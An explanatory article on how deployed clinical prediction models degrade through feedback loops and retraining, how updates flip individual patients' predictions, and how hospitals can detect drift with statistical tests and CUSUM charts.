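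The cutoff strongly affects how many false deaths enter the records. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, a false positive rate of 0.19 adds 171 false deaths in the first year, which is more than the number of real deaths. A rate of 0.09 adds 81.

The team compared logistic regression with neural networks of up to four hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. On clean records, the largest network did best once it had enough data. With altered records and an initial false positive rate of 0.2, it got worse much faster than logistic regression because it was flexible enough to fit the false deaths closely. At a rate of 0.1, model size made no clear difference. Standard methods for limiting a network's flexibility reduced the damage substantially.

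The effect of retraining frequency also depended on the training window. When the team kept all past data, frequency made no significant difference. When they used a moving window that discarded old data, retraining more often did more harm, because altered records soon made up a larger share of the window. In the 2020 simulations, refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst methods. A short window helps a model recover from a change of record system because it drops the old codes. In a feedback loop, however, it drops the only records the model has not affected.

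Most of the 2022 experiments set p to 1, so every false alarm takes effect, as if the model made the decisions alone. Adam and colleagues call this a worst case. In the count above, it would raise deaths from 100 to 271 per 1,000 patients in the first year, which a hospital would almost certainly notice. When only half of the false alarms took effect, the model deteriorated less, even compared with a model that had half the false positive rate and p = 1. The 2020 paper also varied how often clinicians followed the model, and the false positive rate rose more slowly the less they trusted it.

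The simulations show how error amplification could happen in a hospital, but not how often it does. The 2022 paper cites a real case from outside medicine. Malik (2020) analyzed the house price estimates on the property website Zillow and found that they amplified pricing errors, and in particular that overestimates pushed prices up.

### Simulating alarms that work

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated mainly contamination bias, using records from intensive care units in New York and Boston. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in October 2023. They varied from 0% to 75% the share of correct alarms that prevented the outcome. Because they reset the cutoff after each update to keep catching 90% of cases, much of the damage appeared as a loss of specificity, the share of negative cases that a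 model leaves unflagged.

The study used data from 130,000 admissions and covered three scenarios. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the losses in the published version:

| What the simulated hospital does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds a new model that predicts death | 8% to 15% of specificity |
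| Uses both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy |

These losses are relative. In the Boston data, when 5% of correct alarms prevented a death, one retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so the false positive rate rose from 56% to 73%.

In the second scenario, using one model damages the data later used to train another. Of 1,074 deaths in the New York training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney-injury alarms prevented an injury, 185 of those deaths were recorded as survivals instead. A mortality model trained on the altered records had a specificity of 0.54, compared with 0.63 for one trained on the unaltered records. AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

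In the third scenario, neither model is retrained. When staff act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction may no longer be valid. Effective accuracy is the share of predictions that are still valid and correct. When staff acted on 10% of predictions, 118 kidney predictions and 141 death predictions became invalid. At 75%, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in a patient's treatment.

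The loss in the first scenario seems very large for such a small effect. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model catches 90 of them, preventing 5% of those deaths changes only four or five records. But the simulation also included neglect, by changing the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly left unflagged. With a specificity of 0.6, that adds about five deaths among patients who looked safe. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the model may then need a much lower cutoff, which produces many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining harmed the model even without neglect, but their main results include it. Because of this, and because performance varied widely from one period to the next, the study is better evidence that retraining can do harm than of how much harm it does.

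The team also evaluated the retrained models on records that still contained the earlier altered outcomes, so part of the measured loss may come from those records. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, isolated this effect by keeping a model fixed and simulating treatments that its alarms might prompt. The model's measured AUROC fell as the treatments became more common and more effective. The same effect appears in the earlier count, where 60 of the 100 alarms were correct but only 30 appear correct in the records after treatment. A hospital might retrain or abandon a useful model because the treatments it prompts make it appear less accurate.

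The two groups of simulations produced conflicting results about flexible models. Adam and colleagues found that simple models held up best, whereas Vaid and colleagues found that a flexible method based on decision trees did better than a simple linear one. The difference may come from the mechanisms they simulated or the models they compared. In the published version of their study, Vaid and colleagues recommend that developers simulate their updating plan at each hospital, which seems sensible given this disagreement.

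Models that detect a condition patients already have are less exposed to this problem, because treatment cannot change whether a patient had the condition when the model made its diagnosis. They can still affect other models by changing which patients receive care and how they fare.

### CHARTwatch, a system in use in Toronto

In October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto began using CHARTwatch, a model that predicts which patients on medical wards will deteriorate. Before deciding whether to retrain it, the hospital's researchers tried to measure how often its alerts changed outcomes. A poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, reports the results.

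The team surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with later clinical action. The expected alerts may have changed little because clinicians may already have been treating those patients. The alerts they disagreed with may also have changed little, because clinicians did not act on them.

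The team then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions. In the setting closest to what they had observed, the model flags 70% of the patients who would deteriorate, and alerts save 10% of those flagged. Out of 100 patients who would deteriorate, alerts would save seven, so the records would contain 93 of the 100 events. This is a much smaller distortion than in the count above, where half the arrests disappeared.

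The estimated loss of AUROC was under 2% at each retraining, but the losses add up. If each retraining lowered AUROC by one percentage point, five retrainings would reduce it from 0.85 to 0.80.

This estimate is more relevant than the earlier worst cases because its assumptions are based on a deployed system, but it still comes from simulated retraining at one hospital. The share of patients saved is also uncertain because it relies on clinicians' judgement and chart review, which can't show what would have happened without the alert. A hospital where staff follow alerts more often, or where treatment works better, should expect a larger loss.

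### What the remedies cost

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, but hospitals still have to find a method that works. Most methods depend on knowing which predictions staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to start recording this immediately, and note that a hospital without suitable software would have to stop using its model until it had the software. Even a complete log cannot show whether a doctor who treated a patient after an alert would have done something else without it.

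Asking clinicians for their opinion before and after they see the prediction would give a better idea of the model's influence. Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest doing this for a random sample of patients, because doing it for every patient would interrupt too much work.

**Removing altered outcomes.** Before retraining, Colacci and colleagues tried removing every patient who had an alert but no event, and report that this may help. In the example of 100 flagged patients, this would remove the 30 whom treatment saved and the 40 who were never in danger. The remaining 30 all had an arrest, so the model would learn from these records that the sign carries a 100% risk. This error might not lower the AUROC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk.

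Removing every flagged patient avoids that error but leaves no new data about the patients who matter most, so the model must be retrained on older records for them. Removing these patients was the most effective remedy in both of Adam's studies, but it also raised AUROC when there was no feedback loop, so part of the benefit may be specific to the Boston data. In Vaid's simulations, removing patients whose predictions staff had acted on did not fully restore performance.

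Suppose a hospital knew which 30 patients the treatment had saved. If it removed only those patients from the training data, 30 of the remaining 70 would have had an arrest, and the model would learn a risk of 43%. To get back to 60%, the hospital would have to record the 30 saved patients as arrests. In practice it cannot identify them, because a patient saved by treatment looks the same in the records as one who was never in danger.

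**Modelling the treatment.** Another approach is to make treatment an input, so the model can distinguish treated from untreated patients. But doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so treatment often appears to raise the risk. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* notes that models commonly estimate the effect of blood pressure drugs in the wrong direction. A developer can instead fix the effect at its known causal value, but this makes the predictions less accurate. The paper proposes using an ordinary prediction at a patient's first visit and a separate component for later changes in treatment.

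Ansari and colleagues use the estimated effect of treatment to correct the measured performance of a model:

true share of correct alarms = recorded share + (events prevented ÷ all patients) ÷ (share of patients flagged)

If the 100 flagged patients are among 1,000 in the hospital, the result is 0.30 + 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.60, which is correct. The 0.03 is difficult to find because it requires an estimate of how well the treatment works, and that estimate is wrong if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the data. Nobody can test for this with the records alone. The correction worked well in simulations, but it applies only to models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence care only through alerts. An owner can also use it to find that a model has not decayed, and so avoid an unnecessary retraining.

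Liley and colleagues suggest choosing a random group of patients for whom the hospital does not calculate the score. These patients' outcomes show the risk without the model, so the hospital can use them to retrain and evaluate it. Comparing their outcomes with those of the other patients also shows whether the score helps.

The objection is that unscored patients lose any benefit of the model. To measure the 60% risk to within 10 percentage points either way with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about 92 patients with the warning sign in the unscored group. If alerts prevent half of all arrests, about 28 of those patients will have an arrest that an alert would have prevented. If alerts prevent only a tenth, as in the most realistic CHARTwatch setting, the number is about six. The hospital would also have less need for clean data in that case, because the retrained model would learn a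 risk of 54%, which is close to the actual 60%.

Ansari and colleagues add that the objection grows stronger once clinicians rely on the model and its use becomes standard care. It is weaker when nobody has shown that the model helps. Ellis and colleagues describe two randomised trials of alerts for kidney injury. The alerts changed what doctors did, but neither trial found a benefit for patients. In one, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with alerts and 8.6% without. Until a trial has shown a benefit, leaving some patients unscored may not harm them, and it is a way to find out whether the model helps.

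Clinicians might also learn from the alerts and change how they treat unscored patients, which would make the comparison less reliable. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* checked for this by testing whether the alerts' effect shrank over time or as clinicians saw more alerts, and found no significant evidence of either.

A hospital that will not withhold scores can compare patients just above and just below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 40%, patients with scores of 39% and 41% are nearly alike, but only the second group triggers an alert, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change during use. Updates complicate the comparison because earlier patients' outcomes affect who gets an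 alert later. The extended method therefore also accounts for the risks that other versions of the model would have given each patient, which is practical if updates are few or gradual. The hospital does not have to withhold any alerts, but it learns their effect only for patients near the cutoff, not for those at the highest risk.

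## Different answers for the same patient after an update: children with type 1 diabetes

AUROC, calibration and the false positive rate measure a model's performance across many patients. An update can leave all three unchanged and still change the answer for a particular patient who has not changed. Repeatability means that a system gives the same case the same answer every time, including after an update.

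### Flips that help and flips that harm

The flip rate is the share of cases whose predicted class changes from one model version to the next:

flip rate = (cases for which the new and old predictions differ) / (all cases)

Both versions have to score the same cases, or the difference might come from the patients.

In the two-feature example, the hospital that retrains on the last quarter switches from following S to following T at the start of quarter 4, and its accuracy rises from 75% to 90%. The update corrects the answer for the 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of patients for whom T is right and S is wrong, and introduces an error for the 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5% for whom the reverse holds. In total, the answer changes for 30% of patients.

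With only two possible answers, every flip either corrects an error or creates one, so

flip rate = gain in accuracy + 2 × share of new errors

which here is 15% + 2 × 7.5% = 30%. No update could gain 15 points without flipping at least 15% of the answers. The other half of the flips gained nothing, because they were new errors and the corrections that made up for them.

Some updates change patients' answers without changing overall accuracy. Suppose the hospital had another sign that also matches the outcome 75% of the time, independently of S among patients with the same outcome. A model that follows this sign is exactly as accurate as one that follows S, but the two disagree about 37.5% of patients. Switching from one model to the other would correct the answer for half of those patients and make it wrong for the other half.

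Model multiplicity is the existence of several models with nearly equal accuracy that disagree about individual cases. The set of such models contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which two models from the set differ, averaged over all pairs. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, use this set to anticipate how many answers an update will change, since the replacement may well come from it.

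### How much of an answer is chance

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define self-consistency as the probability that two models agree about a case when the same method produced both from different samples of data. To estimate it, they draw B random samples from the training records, fit a model on each, and count how many predict yes (B₁) and no (B₀):

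self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B−1))

If 90 of 100 models predict yes, self-consistency is 0.82. If the models split evenly, it is about 0.5, the lowest possible value, and a model picked at random is equally likely to predict yes or no. The measure doesn't depend on the true outcome, so all 100 models can agree and still be wrong.

Cooper and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a widely used US dataset on reoffending. Their 100 logistic regressions all gave the same prediction for one person, but their predictions for another were split about evenly. With random forests, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5.

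Answers can also change when the training data stay the same. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained neural networks 100 times on identical records and varied only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order in which it processes the data. They used simulated records and a dataset of heart attack patients. Changing the seed alone could shift a patient's predicted risk about as much as drawing a new training set. Logistic regression fitted with a standard solver reaches the same solution every time on the same data.

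Ordinary tests would not reveal the difference, because every type of model was between 74.0% and 74.1% accurate when trained on 5,000 simulated records. In the simulation, the instability was concentrated among people at intermediate risk. It matters most near the cutoff for treatment, where a small change in estimated risk can change what a doctor does. Retraining a neural network may therefore change some patients' answers even if nothing has drifted. A hospital could reproduce its model exactly by fixing the random seed, but those patients' answers would still depend on which seed it picked.

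### Six batches of children

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) measured how retraining a model affected its predictions for 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, most of them children. Wearable sensors recorded their blood glucose continuously, and four US datasets supplied about 11,300 patient-weeks of these readings. The model used summaries of the readings, such as the time spent in the healthy range, to predict high-risk weeks. In a high-risk week, glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours on more than three occasions.

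The team divided each dataset into six batches in date order, with each child in only one batch, and simulated an update after each batch. They tested every version on the next batch and on a fixed tenth of the patients. All versions were logistic regressions, the most stable of the four methods they tried, so a more flexible model might have flipped more answers.

The study compared four strategies, including retraining on a random subset of all past records, about the size of one batch. The table gives the range of results across separate analyses by sex, age, household income and caregivers' education. Arbitrariness is derived from self-consistency, and lower values mean that models trained on resampled data agree more often. The last two columns give the difference between groups in the share of high-risk weeks that the model flags.

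| Training data | AUROC | Arbitrariness | Gap between the sexes | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only, never retrained | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Last batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Random subset of the past | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Full history | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The full history did best on both accuracy and consistency. The random subset was about as large as the last batch but reached nearly the same AUROC as the full history, so accuracy seems to depend on having records from many children and dates. A batch contained only about 21 children on average. The random subset's arbitrariness was closer to that of the last batch, so consistency seems to depend more on the number of records.

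The model retrained on only the last batch was no more accurate than the model that was never retrained. Both had learned from a single batch, so much of the benefit of updating in this study probably came from having more data rather than newer data.

Updates flipped 0% to 7% of predictions between consecutive versions. Models of nearly equal accuracy trained on the full history disagreed on far more predictions, about 20% to 32%, although the disagreement usually shrank as data accumulated. Consecutive versions probably differ less partly because they share many training records. A low flip rate therefore doesn't prove that the data support only one answer for a child. The clinic may have started with one of several defensible answers and kept it.

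The study also reports more flips for some groups. It classes a child's predictions as unstable if more than 20% of them flip across updates. This was true for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones, and for 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys. These differences involve very few children. If the study had equal numbers of girls and boys, about 13 girls and 10 boys would have unstable predictions.

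An AUROC of 0.65 is modest, so when two versions disagree about a child, neither answer deserves much confidence. The study covers a single disease, and some of its results conflict. According to the text, last-batch retraining consistently widened the gaps between groups, but in the results table it has the smallest gap between the sexes. The text also gives 31.9% as the average share of individuals who had a period of low self-consistency, while the figures by group range from about 9% to 17%. Retraining on the full history was more consistent in all four analyses, and that result is more dependable than the findings about particular groups.

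### What a flip means to the people involved

Clinicians learn from experience when to trust a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) describes a doctor who has learned to rely on a model for elderly patients. The model predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy. An update raises the accuracy to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may now make the wrong decision for some of them.

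They tested the idea with an online game in which paid participants judged 150 objects with the help of an automated adviser that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Participants could also work out the answer themselves and earn nothing. Always accepting the advice would have earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so to make money they had to learn which kinds of object the adviser got wrong.

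Halfway through the experiment, an update raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. Participants did better than before if the update introduced no new errors, but if it introduced some, they did worse than participants whose adviser had not changed. Each mistake on a type of case where they had learned to trust the adviser cancelled the earnings from four correct answers. The adviser's errors followed simple rules, such as failing on blue squares, and participants found out immediately whether it had been right. Clinicians have neither advantage, so they might need longer to adjust.

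If a model classifies a child as high-risk one month and low-risk the next, the child's glucose control may have improved, or the clinic may have installed a new version of the model. The parents cannot know which unless someone tells them. If the classification depends on a random seed, two children with identical readings could receive different care, and no doctor could justify the difference to either family.

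Auditors who test a single model can misjudge the method that produced it. For logistic regressions trained on COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues found that the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white people averaged 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Two auditors testing different models produced by the same procedure could therefore get different results, with one finding almost no gap and the other a gap of four points. An auditor investigating a complaint also needs the exact version that gave the disputed answer, which is available only if the owner kept it.

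### The argument about update opacity

The philosopher Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that updating creates a problem of its own, which he calls update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot explain why its current version gives one answer for a set of inputs when an earlier version gave another. His argument runs as follows:

1. Data drift, so owners have to update their models.
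2. Even a small update can change the answer for identical inputs. Copies of the same model can also come to disagree if hospitals update them separately.
3. The newer answer is not always the better one, even if the new version is more accurate on average.
4. Clinicians rely on what they have learned about a model's strengths and weaknesses, and an update makes some of that knowledge obsolete.
5. Clinicians cannot find out why the two versions differ.
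6. They therefore cannot tell whether a changed answer is an improvement, and they need longer to relearn when to trust the model. Patients are at greater risk in the meantime.

The second and third premises are well supported. Answers flipped in the diabetes study even though logistic regression is a fairly stable method. In the two-feature example, an update that gained 15 points still gave 7.5% of patients a new wrong answer. The online game supports the fourth premise.

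The fifth depends on the model. In the two-feature example, anyone can see that a patient's answer changed because the weight of T rose from 0 to 2.20. Hatherley accepts that simple models avoid the problem and suggests that they may often be the best choice for important decisions. But knowing why an answer changed does not show whether the change was right. To judge that, a doctor would also need to know how long the building work will last.

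Hatherley gives two replies to the objection that clinicians need no explanation if tests show that the new version is more reliable. First, reliability depends on which patients are counted. A version might do better in the population as a whole but worse in one hospital or for one group of patients, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. Second, what matters is how well the clinician and the model do together, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

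Another objection is that doctors also change their minds, and that medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley agrees that unexplained changes cause problems in these cases too, and cites the confusion among health workers when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He still thinks models are worse, because a colleague can answer questions, a doctor's judgement is less likely to swing after a minor change in the evidence, and one model can influence millions of decisions. The first reason applies less well to guidelines, because a doctor on a ward can rarely consult the people who wrote them.

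Leaving a model frozen also causes problems. The Perth model that nobody retrained made steadily worse bed forecasts, and in the diabetes study the model that was never retrained had the largest gap between the sexes. Freezing doesn't even protect what clinicians have learned about a model, because its errors shift as patients change, and clinicians get no update notice to warn them. Hatherley accepts in his first premise that updates are necessary, so his argument better supports making them less disruptive than avoiding them.

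He considers two ways of informing users. Software could explain why two versions differ, but the explanation would only approximate how they work and might falsely reassure people. Developers could summarize the changes after each update, but this is impractical if they update every other day, and a summary describes general performance rather than the individual patient.

### Keeping successive versions close

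Owners can also choose new versions that resemble the old ones. Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, choose a whole sequence of models f₁ to f_B, one for each update, that minimises

d(f₁, f₂) + d(f₂, f₃) + … + d(f_(B−1), f_B)

subject to the condition that, for every update b,

error(f_b) ≤ (1 + α) × (lowest error on the data available at update b)

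Here d is the distance between two models and α is the loss of accuracy the owner will accept. If the lowest error is 20% and α is 0.05, any model with an error of up to 21% qualifies. For logistic regression, d can be the sum of the squared differences between coefficients. For other models, d can measure the difference in how much the two models rely on each input.

The team trains a pool of candidate models for each update and discards those that are not accurate enough. A shortest-path algorithm, like the one in a route planner, then picks one model per update so that the total distance between successive models is as small as possible. Suppose two very different kinds of model, A and B, both qualify at three successive updates, with A slightly more accurate at the first and third and B at the second. Picking the most accurate model each time gives A, B, A, with two large changes. The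 algorithm stays with A and gives up a little accuracy at the second update. When new data come in, the team recalculates the whole sequence and deploys the last model in it.

The method was tested on records of 168,815 patients from a hospital system in Connecticut, using models that predicted who would die in hospital or leave for hospice care. With α set to 0.01, AUROC fell by 1.2% for logistic regression and hardly at all for tree-based models. The distance between successive models fell by 5.5% for logistic regression and by 20% for boosted trees, the type the hospital uses. In a simulation of ten successive deployments with boosted trees, the distance between the new model and its predecessor was smaller than under ordinary retraining in eight cases, the same in one and larger in one. The average distance fell by about 12%.

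These gains are modest and concern the models' structure, not patients' answers. Two models that rely on the same inputs to the same degree can still disagree about patients near the cutoff. The Connecticut data also showed no obvious drift, so the test does not reveal how the method behaves when a model needs to change.

The method would not have kept T out of the model in the two-feature example. On quarter 4's records alone, the model that follows T has an error of 10% and the one that follows S has an error of 25%, so unless α is at least 1.5, the accuracy condition rules out the S model before distance is considered. Limiting change prevents flips that gain little accuracy, but a spurious correlation can seem to improve accuracy a great deal while it lasts.

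### Testing an update for compatibility

Bansal and colleagues propose a score that counts only the harmful flips:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

When the hospital switches from S to T, the compatibility score on quarter 4 is 67.5/75, or 0.90. Ordinary retraining can produce a much lower score. Bansal and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict deaths in hospital on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 0.40, so the new version was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

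To raise the score, they add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = loss on all cases + λ × (loss on the cases that the old version got right)

A larger λ means fewer new errors but eventually lower accuracy. In their tests, the early gains in compatibility cost little.

This score depends on the cutoff, which makes it awkward for models that only rank patients. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) therefore counts pairs of patients, as AUROC does. Its measure is the share of pairs the old version ranked correctly that the new version also ranks correctly. Suppose there are four pairs and the old version ranks three correctly. If the new version gets two of those three right, plus the fourth, its AUROC is still 0.75 but its compatibility is 0.67. On hospital mortality data, training for this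 measure raised it by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) without lowering AUROC.

An overall score can hide which patients an update makes worse off. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, an update pushed patients without laboratory results down the alert list. Training methods that protected those patients' order helped only a little, but separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results reversed most or all of the loss at two hospitals, with almost no drawback. The study also reports the share of old errors that each update corrects, because an exact copy of the old model would be perfectly compatible but improve nothing.

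A more serious weakness is that agreeing with the old version raises an update's compatibility score even if the old version relied on a spurious correlation. At the end of quarter 5, the hospital retrains and switches from T back to S. Of the patients the T model got right in that quarter, the S model gets 75% right, so this update scores 0.75. The earlier switch to T scored 0.90. A hospital that required a score of at least 0.8 would have accepted T and then rejected the update back to S. Measuring compatibility also requires reliable outcomes, and Hatherley points out that doctors have no universally accepted definition of sepsis or test for it.

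### Averaging models and declining to answer

An owner can make an answer depend less on chance by training many models and taking a majority vote. Suppose each model has a 60% chance of classing a certain child as high-risk, independently of the others. Two single models would disagree about the child 48% of the time, while two votes of 101 models each would disagree only about 4% of the time. But if each model has a 50% chance, the vote does too, however many models are used. In practice the improvement is smaller, because the models all learn from the same records and so are not independent.

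Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system abstain (give no answer) when self-consistency is below a chosen level. At a level of 0.75, at least 87 of 101 models have to agree. On a census dataset, single random forests had an error rate of 17%. With voting and abstention, the error rate was 8% on the cases the system answered and would have been close to 40% on the rest. On COMPAS, however, the same rule would leave almost half of the cases unanswered. Voting in two stages, so that each of the 101 members is itself a vote of many models, leaves fewer cases unanswered but raises the error rate, to 14% on the census data.

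Bilionis and colleagues used a different rule for the children with diabetes. Their system abstains when a case is too far, on average, from the most similar training cases. They limit the share of unanswered cases, for example to 5%. In several datasets, many of the patients without an answer had more flips than the others, so abstaining removed some of the unstable cases. The effect on the remaining predictions varied. In one dataset, accuracy improved a little and the gaps between income groups shrank. In another, accuracy barely changed, and one measure of the gap between age groups improved while the other got worse.

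Children in lower-income households were more likely to have no prediction for more than 10% of their weeks (8.4%, compared with 5.3% in higher-income households), as were children whose caregivers had less education (8.0%, compared with 5.5% for those whose caregivers had more). According to the paper's text, abstention affected boys more, but its table shows the opposite, with 6.8% of girls and 5.9% of boys affected.

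Cooper and colleagues argue that uneven abstention can be reasonable, since passing a case to a person may be better than giving one group more arbitrary answers. Whether it is better depends on whether that person has the time and information to decide well. If a clinic for poorer families has fewer staff, abstention gives the most extra work to the clinic least able to handle it. Retraining also changes which cases count as unusual, so the system can stop or resume giving an answer for the same child after an update.

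Neither rule would have helped the hospital with the two doors in quarter 5. Models trained on resampled records from quarter 4 would all have followed T and so agreed about every patient. Every combination of S and T had already occurred in the training data, so no patient would have looked unusual. The system would have answered every case and been wrong in half of them.

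## Detecting harmful drift: Toronto hospital data and a misled detector

Drift detectors are statistical procedures that raise an alarm when the data or the model's errors change more than chance would explain. They are meant to warn staff of failures like the one in quarter 5 at the hospital with two doors. Timely warning is difficult because changes in the inputs, which show up first, are often harmless, and direct evidence of harm arrives only with the outcomes.

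### What an owner can monitor, and when

A hospital can check a model's inputs and predictions almost as soon as a patient arrives, but it can't measure errors or calibration until the outcomes are known, which can take a year, as in the lung transplant study. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) review both kinds of monitoring in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*. They find that tracking performance gives the clearest evidence, but is better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring because it requires outcomes. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical models, recommends watching the inputs, the predicted risks and the model's confidence in the meantime, then testing the model again on data from new patients.

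Predictions can also change because a supplier has changed the model. An owner can check for this by periodically rerunning the same cases. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which researchers gave GPT-4, a large language model, the same radiology exam questions several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Since the questions were identical, the difference came from a new version of the model or from randomness in its answers.

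### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test compares a set of old records with a set of new ones. Its null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution:

p_old(x) = p_new(x)

The test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. If this probability, the p-value, is below a chosen level such as 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis and raises an alarm.

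For a single numerical input such as age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every age, it compares the share of old records at or below that age with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap. Suppose 30% of last year's children were under two, compared with 45% of this month's, and no other age gives a larger gap. The statistic is then 0.15. With n records in each sample, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

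1.36 × √(2/n)

which is 0.19 for 100 records, 0.14 for 200 and 0.019 for 10,000. A gap of 0.15 therefore triggers no alarm with 100 children but does with 200. With 10,000, a gap of two percentage points is enough, whether or not it matters to the model.

Testing many inputs separately produces false alarms, an average of four or five per round with 91 independent inputs and a 5% significance level. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.00055 here. With this correction, the same gap needs about 2.2 times as many records to trigger an alarm.

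Other tests compare all inputs at once. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for nearly identical records and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = (average similarity among old records) + (average similarity among new records) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new records)

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the result should be near zero. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

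Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such methods in *Failing Loudly*, using images of handwritten digits and everyday objects that they altered with noise, rotations and missing categories. Separate tests with the Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. The best approach overall was to test the classifier's ten predicted probabilities for each image instead of the thousands of numbers in the raw image. It detected 19% of the changes with 10 new images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only about half of the small changes.

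Some of the changes it found did not matter. In one collection of photographed objects, the old images showed each object from one side and the new images from the other. The test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues even got an alarm on the standard split of the digit images into training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

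To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, they trained a second model to distinguish new records from old, as the Perth team did with its visits. They then checked the original classifier's accuracy on the images the second model was most certain were new. This check needs only a small fraction of the labels a full test would. It works for images because a person can label them on request, but whether a patient will survive a year can't be known until the year has passed.

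### Tracking the error rate

Once outcomes arrive, an owner can monitor the errors themselves. Machine learning researchers often use the Page–Hinkley test for this. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, point out that it is mathematically the same as the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954 and factories have long used for quality control. Let X_i be 1 if the model's i-th answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The detector starts at U₀ = 0 and calculates

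U_i = max(0, U_(i−1) + X_i − μ₀ − K)

It raises an alarm when U exceeds a limit H. Here μ₀ is the normal error rate, and K is half the smallest increase that the owner wants to detect quickly.

For the model that relies on the east door, μ₀ is 0.10. If the hospital wants to detect a rise to 0.30, K is 0.10, so every error adds 0.8 to U and every correct answer subtracts 0.2. While the building work continues, U falls by an average of 0.1 per patient and keeps returning to zero. After the work ends, U rises by an average of 0.3 per patient. With H = 4, the hospital would get a false alarm about once in 5,800 patients and would detect the failure after about 14 outcomes. A lower H would detect the failure sooner but cause more false alarms.

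The choice of μ₀ also matters. In quality control, μ₀ is a target or an estimate from an earlier stable period. Drift detection software often uses the average of all observations so far, including the current one, so after a change the new errors gradually raise the baseline the detector compares them with. Franck and colleagues consider it more reasonable to leave out the current observation.

Other detectors use different rules. DDM estimates the model's error rate and raises an alarm when the estimate stops becoming more precise as records accumulate. ADWIN keeps a window of past data and compares it statistically with current data. After an alarm, it refills the window with data from after the change.

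### A control chart for calibration

A model can keep the same error rate while its probabilities become less reliable, so Franck and colleagues propose a CUSUM chart for calibration. The chart compares the predicted probability p with an alternative:

g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ)

δ multiplies the odds, and γ stretches or shrinks the log odds. If both are 1, g(p) equals p. The owner chooses the change that would be important to detect, such as a doubling of the odds (δ = 2). After each outcome, the chart adds a step W and never goes below zero:

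W = log(probability of the outcome under g(p) ÷ probability of the outcome under p)

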